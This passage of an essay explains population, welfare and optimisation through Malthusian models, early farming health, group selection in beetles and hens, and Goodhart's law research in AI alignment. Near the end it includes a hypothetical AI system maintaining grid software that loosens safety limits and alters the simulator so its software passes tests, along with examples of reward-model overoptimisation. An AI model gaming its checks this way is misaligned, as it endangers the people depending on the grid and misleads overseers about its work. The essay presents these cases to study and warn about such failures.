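All three density effects are statistically significant, and none of the income effects is. On the figures for the year 1500, a country that had been farming for twice as long as another would have had about two and a half times the population density and about 12% more income per head. With only 31 countries, though, the margin of error includes an income advantage of about a third.

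A rival explanation is that people move to productive places until wages even out. That would also produce dense regions with ordinary incomes, but progress anywhere would then raise incomes everywhere. Ashraf and Galor therefore looked at changes over time. Countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE had larger increases in population density over the following thousand years, but there was no general rise in incomes.

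The weakest part of this argument is the population data, which come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane writes that for most countries the figures before 1500 are "little more than guesses", and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the economy. If they assumed that advanced economies had large populations, the atlas would show dense populations in those places whether or not they existed.

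The income figures, by Angus Maddison, raise the opposite worry. If he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone before industry was about equally poor, that assumption alone would make incomes look flat. Ashraf and Galor note that Maddison suggested he had not done this, and they reran the analysis giving less weight to countries with identical recorded incomes. The effects on income stayed small, although the one for the year 1000 became weakly significant. The effects on density are roughly ten times as large as those on income, so the data would have to be quite bad to create that gap if none existed. But Guinnane's complaint is that the errors are not random, and the exact percentages deserve little trust.

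### What farming did to the first farmers

People began farming about 12,000 years ago. In a 1987 magazine essay, Diamond called it the worst mistake in the history of the human race. In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "history's biggest fraud". Both argue that farming fed many more people but gave most of them worse lives, with a poorer diet, more disease and harder work. Harari measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of a species' DNA, much as Cannell does, and points out that this number can rise while individuals suffer.

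This is a stronger claim than Malthus's. In the valley, people who find a better way of getting food eventually return to one ration each. For farming to leave people worse off than foragers in the long run, it must have lowered the standard of living at which a population replaces itself.

Diamond gives a plausible reason why it did. Foraging mothers have to carry their small children, so they space births about four years apart, while a settled mother can have a baby every two years. In Ashraf and Galor's formula, settling down lowers the cost of raising a child, which lowers long-run income. If that cost fell by a fifth, the valley would end up with 1,250 people, each with 0.8 rations and a welfare of −0.22. More births can also make up for more deaths, so a farming population can keep growing even when its health is so poor that a foraging population would shrink.

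Much of the evidence on health comes from height, because children who are ill or underfed grow less. Diamond reported that men in Greece and Turkey were about six inches (15 cm) shorter by 3000 BCE than foragers had been at the end of the ice ages. But height also depends heavily on genes. Early farmers in Europe were often migrants with different ancestry from the foragers they replaced, so average height might have dropped only because shorter people moved in.

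Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2021), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of prehistoric stature variation*, tried to separate genetic from non-genetic influences on height. They studied 160 prehistoric Europeans with both DNA and an estimate of adult height, in most cases from the long bones, and compared each person's estimated height with the height predicted from their DNA. The 39 people from the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were on average 4.47 cm shorter relative to prediction than the 24 earlier foragers. Heights recovered over the following periods, and by the Iron Age people were 3.95 cm taller relative to prediction than the Neolithic group.

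The DNA predictions explained only about 4% of the variation in height across the sample. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the Neolithic shortfall shrank to 3.48 cm and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and much of the later recovery disappeared. They think this adjustment overcorrects, because ancestry and the DNA score share some of the same information. These figures come from a preprint. The journal version, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), still has "relatively reduced health for early European farmers" in its title.

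Marks on the bones and teeth are harder to interpret. Of the 14 Neolithic people with skulls complete enough to check for three signs of childhood stress, 13 had at least one, but so did 11 of 12 people from the Bronze Age, when average height had already recovered. Hardly any of the complete skulls belonged to foragers, so we can't learn much from them about what changed when farming began.

Other work mostly supports this. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reviews studies of height since the 1980s and finds that they largely confirm a decline with farming, with occasional cases of no decline or a small increase. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, and their title describes impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological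 data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that early farmers in the central Mediterranean were smaller while their population was growing. We would expect this if women's bodies put more energy into having children and less into their own growth, though fighting off disease could also have used up the energy.

Early farmers grew more food but were less healthy. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* points out that they had to do more work to turn a crop into a meal, so they may have worked harder for the same number of calories. They also depended on a narrower range of foods, and in permanent settlements they lived close to their own waste and their animals. Subsistence farmers today have some of the highest rates of child malnutrition of any human population.

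### Mothers who settle down

Some of the Agta of north-east Luzon in the Philippines still move between temporary camps and live mostly by fishing, hunting and gathering, while others have settled and farm, which gives researchers a rare opportunity to observe this change in living people. Anthropologists took blood from 345 Agta and recorded births and deaths. People in large camps that seldom moved were 2.8 times as likely to have a raised white-cell count that suggests viral infection, and people in permanent camps had more intestinal worms. Mothers in permanent camps lost their children at a 63% higher rate than mothers in temporary camps.

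Settled and farming mothers nevertheless ended up with more surviving children, because they had so many more births. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a mobile mother has six children and loses 20% of them, or 1.2 on average, so 4.8 survive. If a settled mother has eight children and their death rate is 63% higher, or about 33%, she loses 2.6 and 5.4 survive. Each settled child is less likely to survive and the mother grieves for more than twice as many children, but natural selection still favours the settled group and its population grows faster.

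The comparison does not isolate the effect of farming. In a follow-up survey, 415 Agta reported their recent illnesses, and settled people had about three times the odds of a gut infection. Settled people were ill more often even though they got more vaccinations and medical treatment near the towns. But the best predictor of illness was where a camp got its water. Camps that used rivers or water pumps had far more illness than camps beside mountain streams. Settled Agta also face discrimination, and officials and missionaries have been pressing the Agta to settle since Spanish colonial times. So although both ways of life are available, we can't assume that those who farm preferred it.

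In Popular Archaeology's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests*, Abigail Page, an anthropologist who works with the Agta, urges caution about applying findings on living foragers to prehistory. She adds that if the first farmers really did work harder, we need to explain why anyone took up farming.

A much larger comparison found a less simple link between farming and births. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) analysed data on 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. The societies that anthropologists label as farmers were not more fertile than the others. Hunter-gatherers averaged about 4.6 children per woman, people with simple gardens 5.6 and intensive farmers 4.1, but the groups overlapped so much that these differences mean little. Among individual women, though,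 those who spent more of their time farming had more children. An increase of one standard deviation in farming was associated with 0.33 more children, and the same increase in foraging with 0.35 fewer, though the foraging result was less certain.

A small increase in family size can cause a population explosion, and an extra third of a child per woman would have been enough. If women in a population that is just replacing itself have 5.33 children each instead of five, and the same share of children survive, the population grows by 6.6% per generation. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, it is about thirteen times as large. This explanation assumes that farming caused the extra births, which a comparison of living women can't establish.

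### What a cemetery leaves out

Skeletons are a biased sample because they come only from people who died. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues named this problem the osteological paradox. Bone lesions take time to form, so an infection leaves them on people who survive it for years but not on people it kills quickly. Suppose the same infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In one village, 60 die within weeks and 40 recover with lesions. In the other, 10 die within weeks and 90 recover with lesions. An archaeologist who later excavates both cemeteries will find lesions on 40% of these skeletons in the deadlier village and 90% in the safer one.

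Population growth also lowers the average age at death in a cemetery, even if nobody's chances of survival change. In a village where half of all people die at five and half at 55, the average age at death is 30. If the number of births grows by 1% a year, the people dying at five come from a larger generation than those dying at 55, and the average age in the cemetery falls to about 24. Since farming populations were growing, we should expect their cemeteries to show a lower average age at death than those of foragers even if farming did no harm.

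Adult height avoids that second problem but not the first. If most stunted forager children died while most stunted farmer children grew up, adult farmers would be shorter even though their childhoods were safer. Comparing each skeleton with its DNA doesn't correct for this. The Agta evidence matters here despite its flaws, because the anthropologists recorded illness and deaths in a living population, and both were higher in the settled camps.

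Results also vary by region. Marciniak and colleagues mention an earlier and larger European comparison, of more than a thousand skeletons, in which average height was similar just before and after farming arrived. Its DNA and bones mostly came from different people, so it could not compare each person's height with the height predicted from their own DNA. Still, its size is a reason to doubt that every European farming community got shorter.

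Diamond and Harari are probably right that farming damaged health in many of the places where it took hold, but the evidence is too uneven to generalize to the whole world. Height and bone lesions also measure only part of welfare, since they don't show whether a forager was bored or spent her life afraid of the next camp.

### When incomes outran numbers

The pattern broke down around 1800, soon after Malthus published his theory. Over the next two centuries, according to Ashraf and Galor, the world's average income per head rose about tenfold. The population also grew about eightfold, so total output must have grown roughly 80-fold. In the valley, a tenfold increase in rations per head would raise each person's welfare by 2.3.

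One reason is that more people can produce more as well as consume more. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits this idea to the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that population growth pushes people to develop better techniques. If twice as many people in the valley found a way to grow twice as much food, each would still have the same ration, and if they grew three times as much, everyone would be better off than before.

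Germany seems to have gone through this change early in the nineteenth century. According to *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, the population could grow in the eighteenth century even while real wages fell. Between 1816 and 1870, higher incomes still led to faster population growth, as Malthus would have expected, but technology now advanced with population quickly enough to fully offset the effect of extra people on living standards.

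The link between income and births has since weakened too. Page and colleagues found that income made almost no difference to how many children a woman had, while more schooling and wage work were associated with fewer children. In a Malthusian valley, a family that gets richer has more children until it is no longer rich, but in much of the world today, the daughters of such a family go to school and have fewer children than their mothers did.

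## Experiments that bred animals by the performance of the group

In the Malthusian valley, families had more or fewer children depending on their own food, and nobody chose which villages would survive. With animals, an experimenter can choose which groups survive. In group selection, an experimenter or the environment keeps or discards whole groups according to a property of the group, such as its size or the total number of eggs its members lay.

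Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, describes a simple version he carried out with thale cress, a small weed. He grew the plants in groups of 16, with nine groups to a treatment. To select groups for large leaves, he measured each group's average leaf area, bred from the three best groups and discarded the other six. To select individuals, he bred from the eight leafiest plants within each group. Under group selection, a small plant in a leafy group reproduces instead of a large plant in a poor group.

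### Wade's flour beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) counted the adults in colonies of flour beetles every 37 days. In one set of colonies he bred from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control set he did not choose between colonies, so the only selection was among beetles in the same colony.

The selected colonies responded within three or four generations. Over nine rounds, the controls fell from an average of over 200 adults to about 50. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that by then the colonies selected for high numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for low numbers averaged 20.

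Selecting for headcount left the high colonies with about three and a half times as many beetles as the controls. But 178 is still fewer than the controls had at the start, so choosing the fullest colonies seems mainly to have prevented a collapse like the one in the controls. Wade attributed that collapse to selection among individuals. This resembles the effect of TekhneMakre's gene A, which spreads within a population while shrinking it.

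Cannibalism can benefit a beetle at its colony's expense. A beetle that eats another's egg gets a meal and removes a future competitor of its young, but the colony loses a future adult. Wade found that group selection had changed the beetles' cannibalism, fertility, body weight and speed of development.

### Cannibalism instead of restraint

Before the mid-1960s, some biologists explained animal behaviour as being for the good of the group. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* mentions one such idea, that a species reproduces less ahead of a shortage. Yudkowsky criticises this idea in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. If some foxes have fewer cubs so that the rabbits last, the cubs of unrestrained foxes will eat the spared rabbits.

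His condition for restraint to spread is C/B < F, where C is what the fox loses by restraint, B is what its neighbours gain, and F is the average relatedness between the fox and them. Suppose a fox gives up one surviving cub and its neighbours raise four more in total. C/B is then 1/4, so restraint spreads only if the neighbours are, on average, more closely related to the fox than half-siblings are.

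Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which restraint reduces an animal's fitness by 3% and fully restrained groups do twice as well as fully selfish ones. When each group has 25 animals and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of those that die, restrained and selfish types both persist. If the group size rises to 50, or the reduction in fitness to 6%, the restrained type disappears.

Wade could make selection between groups much stronger than it usually is in nature. Yudkowsky points out that when Wade selected for small colonies, the adult beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae rather than to breed less. Yudkowsky thinks the earlier biologists had looked only for solutions they found attractive, and so missed an uglier one that selection could reach more easily.

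This is a good warning about what a low headcount can mean, but it slightly oversimplifies the result. The beetles' fertility also changed, so cannibalism may not explain the whole difference. Numbers were also falling in the controls, where nobody was selecting for small colonies. The restraint that biologists had imagined was supposed to save a group from famine, whereas Wade selected small colonies regardless of how they became small.

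A count of the 20 adults in one of the low colonies would leave out the larvae they had eaten, so the colony might seem to be doing well, with plenty of flour for each adult.

### Muir's laying hens

Hens that live in groups peck out each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. Farmers usually deal with this by trimming the hens' beaks, which is painful. Muir (1996) tried to solve the problem by breeding instead, in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*. Starting in 1982 with White Leghorns, he housed the offspring of each cock together in a cage, with their beaks intact, and kept or rejected each family as a group.

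| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived per year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The mortality figures are for generations 2 and 6. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By generation 6, selected hens in shared cages had about the same mortality as unselected hens in one-bird cages, which was 9.1%.

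Eggs per hen housed means a cage's eggs divided by the number of hens put into it, including those that died. It is roughly the number of days survived times the daily laying rate, or 169 × 0.52 = 88 at first and 348 × 0.68 = 237 later. Longer survival alone would have raised the figure from 88 to about 181, and faster laying alone would have raised it to about 115, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

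Some of the change could have had other causes, because conditions may have improved between generations and the unselected hens lived alone. A later experiment dealt with this by putting three lines of hens in 12-bird cages, all with intact beaks. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report that by 58 weeks of age 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of unselected hens from the same original stock. The third line came from a commercial breeder that had kept selecting that stock for about 20 years, and 89% of those hens died.

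Death rates on farms are typically lower than 89%, because trimmed beaks and dim lights reduce pecking. Durham (2009) says in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* that deaths from aggression and cannibalism in one commercial line rose about tenfold over more than 20 years. That figure must cover only some of the deaths, since a 54% death rate can't rise tenfold.

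When each hen had her own cage, the commercial line laid the most eggs and the unselected line the fewest. In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most.

Muir's comparison line was unselected, and the commercial breeder had judged its hens on what they laid in single-bird cages. In a popular retelling on ProSocial World, Muir also bred from the best layer in each cage and got "psychopaths" who laid well by suppressing their neighbours. The commercial hens had no neighbours to suppress when they were judged, so it is more likely that the breeder's target omitted how a hen treated other hens, and that selecting for eggs happened to make that treatment worse.

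### One hen's effect on the others

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give a formula for this. Suppose a hen's genes change her own output by D and the output of each of her cage mates by S. In a cage of n hens, her genes' total effect is

D + (n − 1)S.

For example, a hen in a 12-bird cage might have genes that add 20 eggs to her own output but reduce that of each of the other 11 hens by three. Her total effect is 20 − 33 = −13. A breeder who compares individual records will choose her, and egg production will fall as her daughters fill the cages. A calmer hen who lays only five extra eggs but allows each of the others to lay one more has a total effect of +16.

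Selecting whole cages takes S into account without anyone watching the hens peck. It works well only if the cage mates are related. If they aren't, a breeder who rejects a cage because of one violent hen also rejects her 11 unrelated victims. In a family, her sisters are likely to share her genes for violence, so bad cages contain more of the genes the breeder wants to remove.

Muir and colleagues describe a test of this with Japanese quail in 16-bird cages. The experimenters selected individual birds for weight at 43 days, using the same procedure for two lines except that they caged one line with half-siblings and the other at random. The line housed with relatives responded about ten times as strongly to selection, and the other line's response was not distinguishable from zero. Fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6% of the birds housed with relatives, compared with 8.5% of those housed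 at random.

Group selection has worked in all of the about a dozen laboratory studies that Goodnight lists, usually better than classical models would suggest. One reason is that it can act on how individuals affect each other. Goodnight selected communities of two flour beetle species for traits such as population size, and the selected communities came to differ, but the differences disappeared when he separated the species.

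According to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, group selection works best if groups are small, closely related and rarely exchange members, and if the survivors of a failed group never breed in another one. A breeder can arrange all of these conditions, but most biologists think the combination is rare in the wild.

### Shorter wheat

Plant breeders may have used group selection without intending to. The plant ecologist Jacob Weiner argues in *Looking in the Wrong Direction for Higher-Yielding Crop Genotypes* (2019) that many gains in crop yields came from making plants less competitive. Wheat plants compete for light much as Sotala's trees do, and a field of tall plants wastes resources on stems. The short cereals of the 1960s Green Revolution put more of those resources into grain.

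Roots are another example. Old wheat varieties from western China spread their roots widely near the surface and competed with neighbouring plants for recent rain. The roots of newer, higher-yielding varieties branch less and grow more steeply downwards, reaching water that the older varieties' roots did not.

Weiner infers that breeders should look for traits that help the field but harm the individual plant. Natural selection has had millions of years to find traits that help both, so he expects little from attempts to engineer more efficient photosynthesis. That prediction is more speculative than his account of past breeding, and he concedes that conditions on farms differ from the conditions plants evolved in. Wheat presumably has no welfare, but it shows how much a group's output can depend on its members competing less.

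### When a group target helps the members

Wade and Muir both scored whole groups and bred from the ones with the best scores. In Wade's low colonies and Muir's cages, individuals differed in how much they harmed those around them, and some of that difference was heritable. Eating a larva improved a low colony's score because it left fewer beetles to count, whereas killing a hen worsened a cage's score because the cage then produced fewer eggs.

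An aggregate target therefore tends to help individuals when the most efficient way to raise it is to keep them alive, and to harm them when it is to let them die. Which is more efficient depends on how the individuals differ. With 68% of hens dying each year, a breeder could gain a lot of eggs by preventing deaths.

This can change as selection goes on. The laying rate of Muir's hens kept rising by about 4% per generation, although most of the gain in survival had come by the third generation. Once few hens are dying, any further increase in eggs has to come mainly from faster laying, which may not be good for the hen.

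It also matters whether the target includes hens that die. Suppose half the hens in a cage die on the first day and the rest lay at the usual rate. Eggs per hen housed falls by half, but eggs per living hen stays the same, so a breeder who selected on eggs per living hen would have no reason to prevent those deaths. The same would be true of eggs per cage if a farmer could replace each dead hen immediately at almost no cost, much as farmers refill sheds of meat chickens.

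Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion paper on behaviour, say that the breeding programme selected for survival as well as egg production. Muir's results show that the two can improve together, but not how much survival would have improved if he had selected for egg production alone.

Keeping individuals alive doesn't guarantee that they live well. If all of Wade's colonies got the same amount of flour, each beetle in the high colonies had less than a third as much flour as a beetle in the controls.

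### Life in a safer cage

Breeding reduced the fighting that lowered a cage's score, but it did not make the birds gentler in every situation. Craig and Muir found that the group-selected hens fought less than unselected hens in 12-bird cages, and that the commercial hens fought most. But the selected males were more aggressive than unselected males when the experimenters put birds in pairs. The selected and unselected hens usually did not differ in fearfulness, and hens in 12-bird cages were more fearful than hens housed alone.

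A typical American battery cage holds five to nine hens and gives each about two-thirds the area of a sheet of A4 paper. The hens can't dust-bathe or build nests, and their bones become weak. Muir's later hens were surely better off than those in generation 2, but they might still prefer a yard to the cage. Yards and open barns also have dangers, including predators, disease and, in large flocks, more pecking.

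Calmer hens could also make it easier for farmers to keep more of them in the same space. Muir and colleagues raise this possibility and warn against using the birds' improved ability to cope as an excuse for extreme conditions. If farmers did that, the hens could lose much of what they had gained, as the people in the valley did after the better plough.

Muir and colleagues are also wary of breeding hens to suit the cage. For cages without dust, a breeder could select hens that no longer dust-bathe. But those hens might still want to dust-bathe, and they would still have parasites, with one less way to get rid of them.

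Group selection also harms the animals in groups that fail. Muir had to house hens from the same family together with intact beaks to find out which families were dangerous, and in generation 2 about two-thirds of the hens died within a year. He bred no chicks from the rejected families. If farms replaced hens like those of generation 2 with hens like those of generation 6, about 59 fewer out of every 100 would die each year, so the deaths avoided could soon outnumber those in the experiment. That would take further breeding, because commercial hens are often crosses between lines. When breeders crossed Muir's hens with a commercial line, the offspring's aggression and mortality were closer to those of the commercial birds.

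## Why a useful measure becomes harmful when it is pushed hard

A breeder who selects cages of hens for egg production may help the hens at first and harm them later. Many other measures also rise with welfare while the gains are easy, then diverge from it. AI safety researchers have classified the ways this can happen and proved some results about how bad it can get.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

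*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal but can see only a measure, and who keeps the options that score high on that measure. The paper divides Goodhart's law into four forms, which often occur together.

In the regressional form, M is G plus random noise, so choosing a high M also means choosing noise that is high by chance. Suppose a government looks for well-run villages by picking those with the fastest population growth. Half the variation in growth comes from how well people live and half from luck, such as a run of mild winters. A village picked this way is still a good choice, but on average only half of its lead in growth reflects better living conditions.

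Manheim and Garrabrant say that every inexact measure has this problem. Demski and Garrabrant think it is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to counter, because a regulator who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the scores accordingly. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law, since the name suggests an unexpected failure and this error comes with any imperfect measure.

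The extremal form occurs when an optimiser goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the link between M and G. Suppose an observer watched the valley with 1,000 rations grow from 10 people to 100, and saw total welfare rise by about two for each person added. If the observer extended that trend in a straight line, they would predict a total of about 2,070 at 1,000 people, where the true total is 0. Here the same rule holds at every size, and the observer has fitted too simple a curve to it. In other cases the rule itself changes. For example, a stream might carry away the waste of 300 people but make everyone ill once there are 400.

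In the causal form, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Where good harvests lead to both more births and better lives, births are a decent sign of good times. A ruler who bans contraception raises births without improving harvests. The ruler could also leave births alone and have the census office inflate the count, much as a teacher might raise everyone's grades. Even a regulator who understands the system perfectly can break the link. If people live well in the emptiest valley and the government sends settlers there for that reason, the valley will soon be as crowded as the others.

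*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example about language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. A model trained to score well could then learn to write longer answers that are no more informative.

The adversarial form occurs only when someone else has different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a capital pays its districts for each resident, a district official has a reason to keep the dead on the register.

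People can distort a measure even when nobody offers them a reward for raising it. Suppose a ministry wants to invest in districts with healthy people and uses population growth to identify them. Growth also depends on migration, so a developer who knows how the ministry chooses can steer migrants to districts where he owns land. The ministry will then tend to choose those districts, although his owning land there has nothing to do with anyone's health.

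According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, so the experiments probably did not capture the adversarial form. Its findings, by its own account, might not hold for stronger models.

### What happens to omitted attributes

These four forms leave open how bad the outcome can get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works this out for targets that omit some attributes of the world, using a model with a human and a robot. The human's utility, meaning how good the human finds the world overall, rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and they all compete for limited resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The human gives the robot a target that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot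 keeps pushing that target up.

Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that while any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something in the target. This raises the target, so the process has not yet settled.

In the valley, headcount is the target and rations per person are the omitted attribute. There are at most 1,000 rations to share, and a population can't sustain itself on less than one each. At 1.01 rations per person there is food for 990 people, and cutting everyone to one ration makes room for ten more. A headcount maximiser therefore makes the cut, however much people would mind, because the target doesn't include their feelings about food.

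Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result may not be bad. If people could not sustain their numbers on fewer than three rations, a headcount maximiser would leave everyone with three, which is a decent living in the valley. The theorem also requires the omitted attributes to compete with the target, and the hens' survival in Muir's cages did not compete with it. Folk singing would probably survive under a headcount maximiser too, as long as it took no time away from the harvest.

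Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions that together make harm certain. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can make this true, since a tenth ration is worth less than a second and losing the last one is a disaster. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimisation will end with utility below any level you name, whatever the starting point or the robot's method.

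Things can improve for a while before they get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The target includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with plenty of variety and well-being, and the optimiser raises revenue and engagement equally.

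| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Target | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises throughout, while utility rises by a quarter and then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked the site at the second stage would have good evidence that the target worked.

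### How large the errors can get

A measure can also capture the right thing with some error (M = G + error). El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome then depends on the tails of the distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has thin tails, so nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, whereas city size has heavy tails, so a few cities are hundreds of times as large as a typical one.

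If the goal and the error both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, their tails are thin. Among the highest-scoring options, the correlation between M and G falls towards zero, so the measure gradually stops being useful for ranking them. But this happens extremely slowly, and stricter selection still improves the goal. If errors are typically a fifth as large as the differences in the goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the measure stays useful until someone is picking roughly the top one in 270,000 options.

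Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. Suppose a census gives each of 10,000 towns a score for living conditions, and the true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. In ten towns, chosen at random, a clerk's error adds 90 points. If a government selects the top 1,000 towns, their true scores average about 9.5. But if it selects only the top ten, it gets the ten towns with errors, whose true scores average about 5, so the stricter selection does no better than picking towns at random.

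El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal that has a maximum and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the goal first rises and then falls back to the average of all the options. Among the top scorers, a higher score tends to go with a worse outcome. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. The highest scores belong to the best options if the goal's tail is heavier, but higher scores eventually go with worse outcomes if the error's tail is heavier.

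Even a very good measure can fail under mild selection if its errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting a group smaller than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply in every case. In one of their examples where both tails are heavy, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million.

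Falling back to the average wastes the effort of selecting but does no other harm. The outcome can be worse than average if large errors are more common where true scores are low. For example, if the ten slips had come from the ten worst-governed towns, whose officials had the most to hide, the government would have picked towns with true scores near 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the true score in this way, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can get, even if the errors average zero.

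They also simulated a recommender whose suggestions change what its user wants. They generated 100,000 random versions of it and scored each one with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the measure produced a user satisfaction of only 986, while the highest satisfaction any version produced was 56,539. They present this as a suggestive example, since the simulated user is modeled with a few lines of algebra.

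In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They distinguish four possible outcomes of increasingly strict selection on the measure.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
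| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

By these definitions, the random census slips are a weak case, and the slips from badly governed towns are close to a strong one. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the outcome is benign as long as the goal varies more than the error, even when the two are correlated.

In their example of a strong case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is low. Oddly, the goal falls faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing how the errors depend on the goal as well as how heavy the tails are, and in practice people can observe neither the goal nor the errors directly. The theorems are more useful as a warning against trusting a high correlation than as a way of calculating how far to push a measure.

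### The right amount of pressure

More capable optimisers are more dangerous when their target is wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score an outcome without regard to how it came about. They imagine an untrained humanoid robot, which would fall over and lie there, useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective would do everything it could to bring about a high-scoring outcome, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases.

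A more realistic example is an AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software and is judged on how few outages occur and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The system loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that its software still passes. This takes considerable skill, and a less capable system would probably have left the grid as it was.

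People can correct a target after they notice a failure, but Marklund and colleagues think there are far too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed target must contain to be safe, and argue that this amount is impractically large in complex environments. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an optimiser that learned one famine was bad could infer nothing about the next. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes that people value equally, but still assume that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. Real preferences have much more structure, so the bound may exaggerate how much a designer has to specify.

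The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. In this version, the optimiser weighs a higher score against a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. A parameter λ, interpreted as optimisation pressure, sets how much the score counts. If some default behaviours are better than others, there is a target and a level of λ at which the optimiser does better on average than the default. This holds however little information the target is allowed to contain.

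A government that wants more births but can only open a few clinics will probably save some infants. If it could search every possible law for the one with the highest birth rate, it might end up with compulsory pregnancy. According to Goldilocks' law, a useful amount of pressure exists for some target, but the government would still need another way to find the target and the amount.

### When numbers are a means to something else

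People may want a larger population because it is useful for something else, and then start to pursue it for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful this can be in a model with three states: an ordinary one, an unpleasant one that leads to something good, and the good thing itself.

Suppose a country sometimes gathers a large workforce to build a sea wall. An ordinary year is worth 0, a year in a crowded work camp is worth −1, and the year the wall goes up is worth 100, after which ordinary life resumes. The country can gather a workforce in only 1% of ordinary years. If it always builds when it can, a full cycle takes about 102 years, and the average year is worth 99 ÷ 102, or 0.97.

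Suppose the planners, knowing that walls need a large workforce, score each camp year as 5 instead of −1. Building at every opportunity then scores 105 ÷ 102, or about 1.03 a year, while keeping everyone in the camp forever scores 5 a year, so they never build the wall. Every year is really worth −1, the worst possible average. Any camp-year score above about 1 would have the same result, even though 1 is only a hundredth of what the wall is worth.

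The trap arises when the thing people want comes rarely and a stage on the way to it is unpleasant but easy to prolong. Marklund and colleagues expect both conditions in many real settings, but their theorem covers only the three-state example.

An AI system could also acquire such a target by learning from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy, and common training methods don't separate the two. Similarly, we can't tell from a government's payments to parents whether it wants children, workers or soldiers.

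### From the farmyard to the broiler shed

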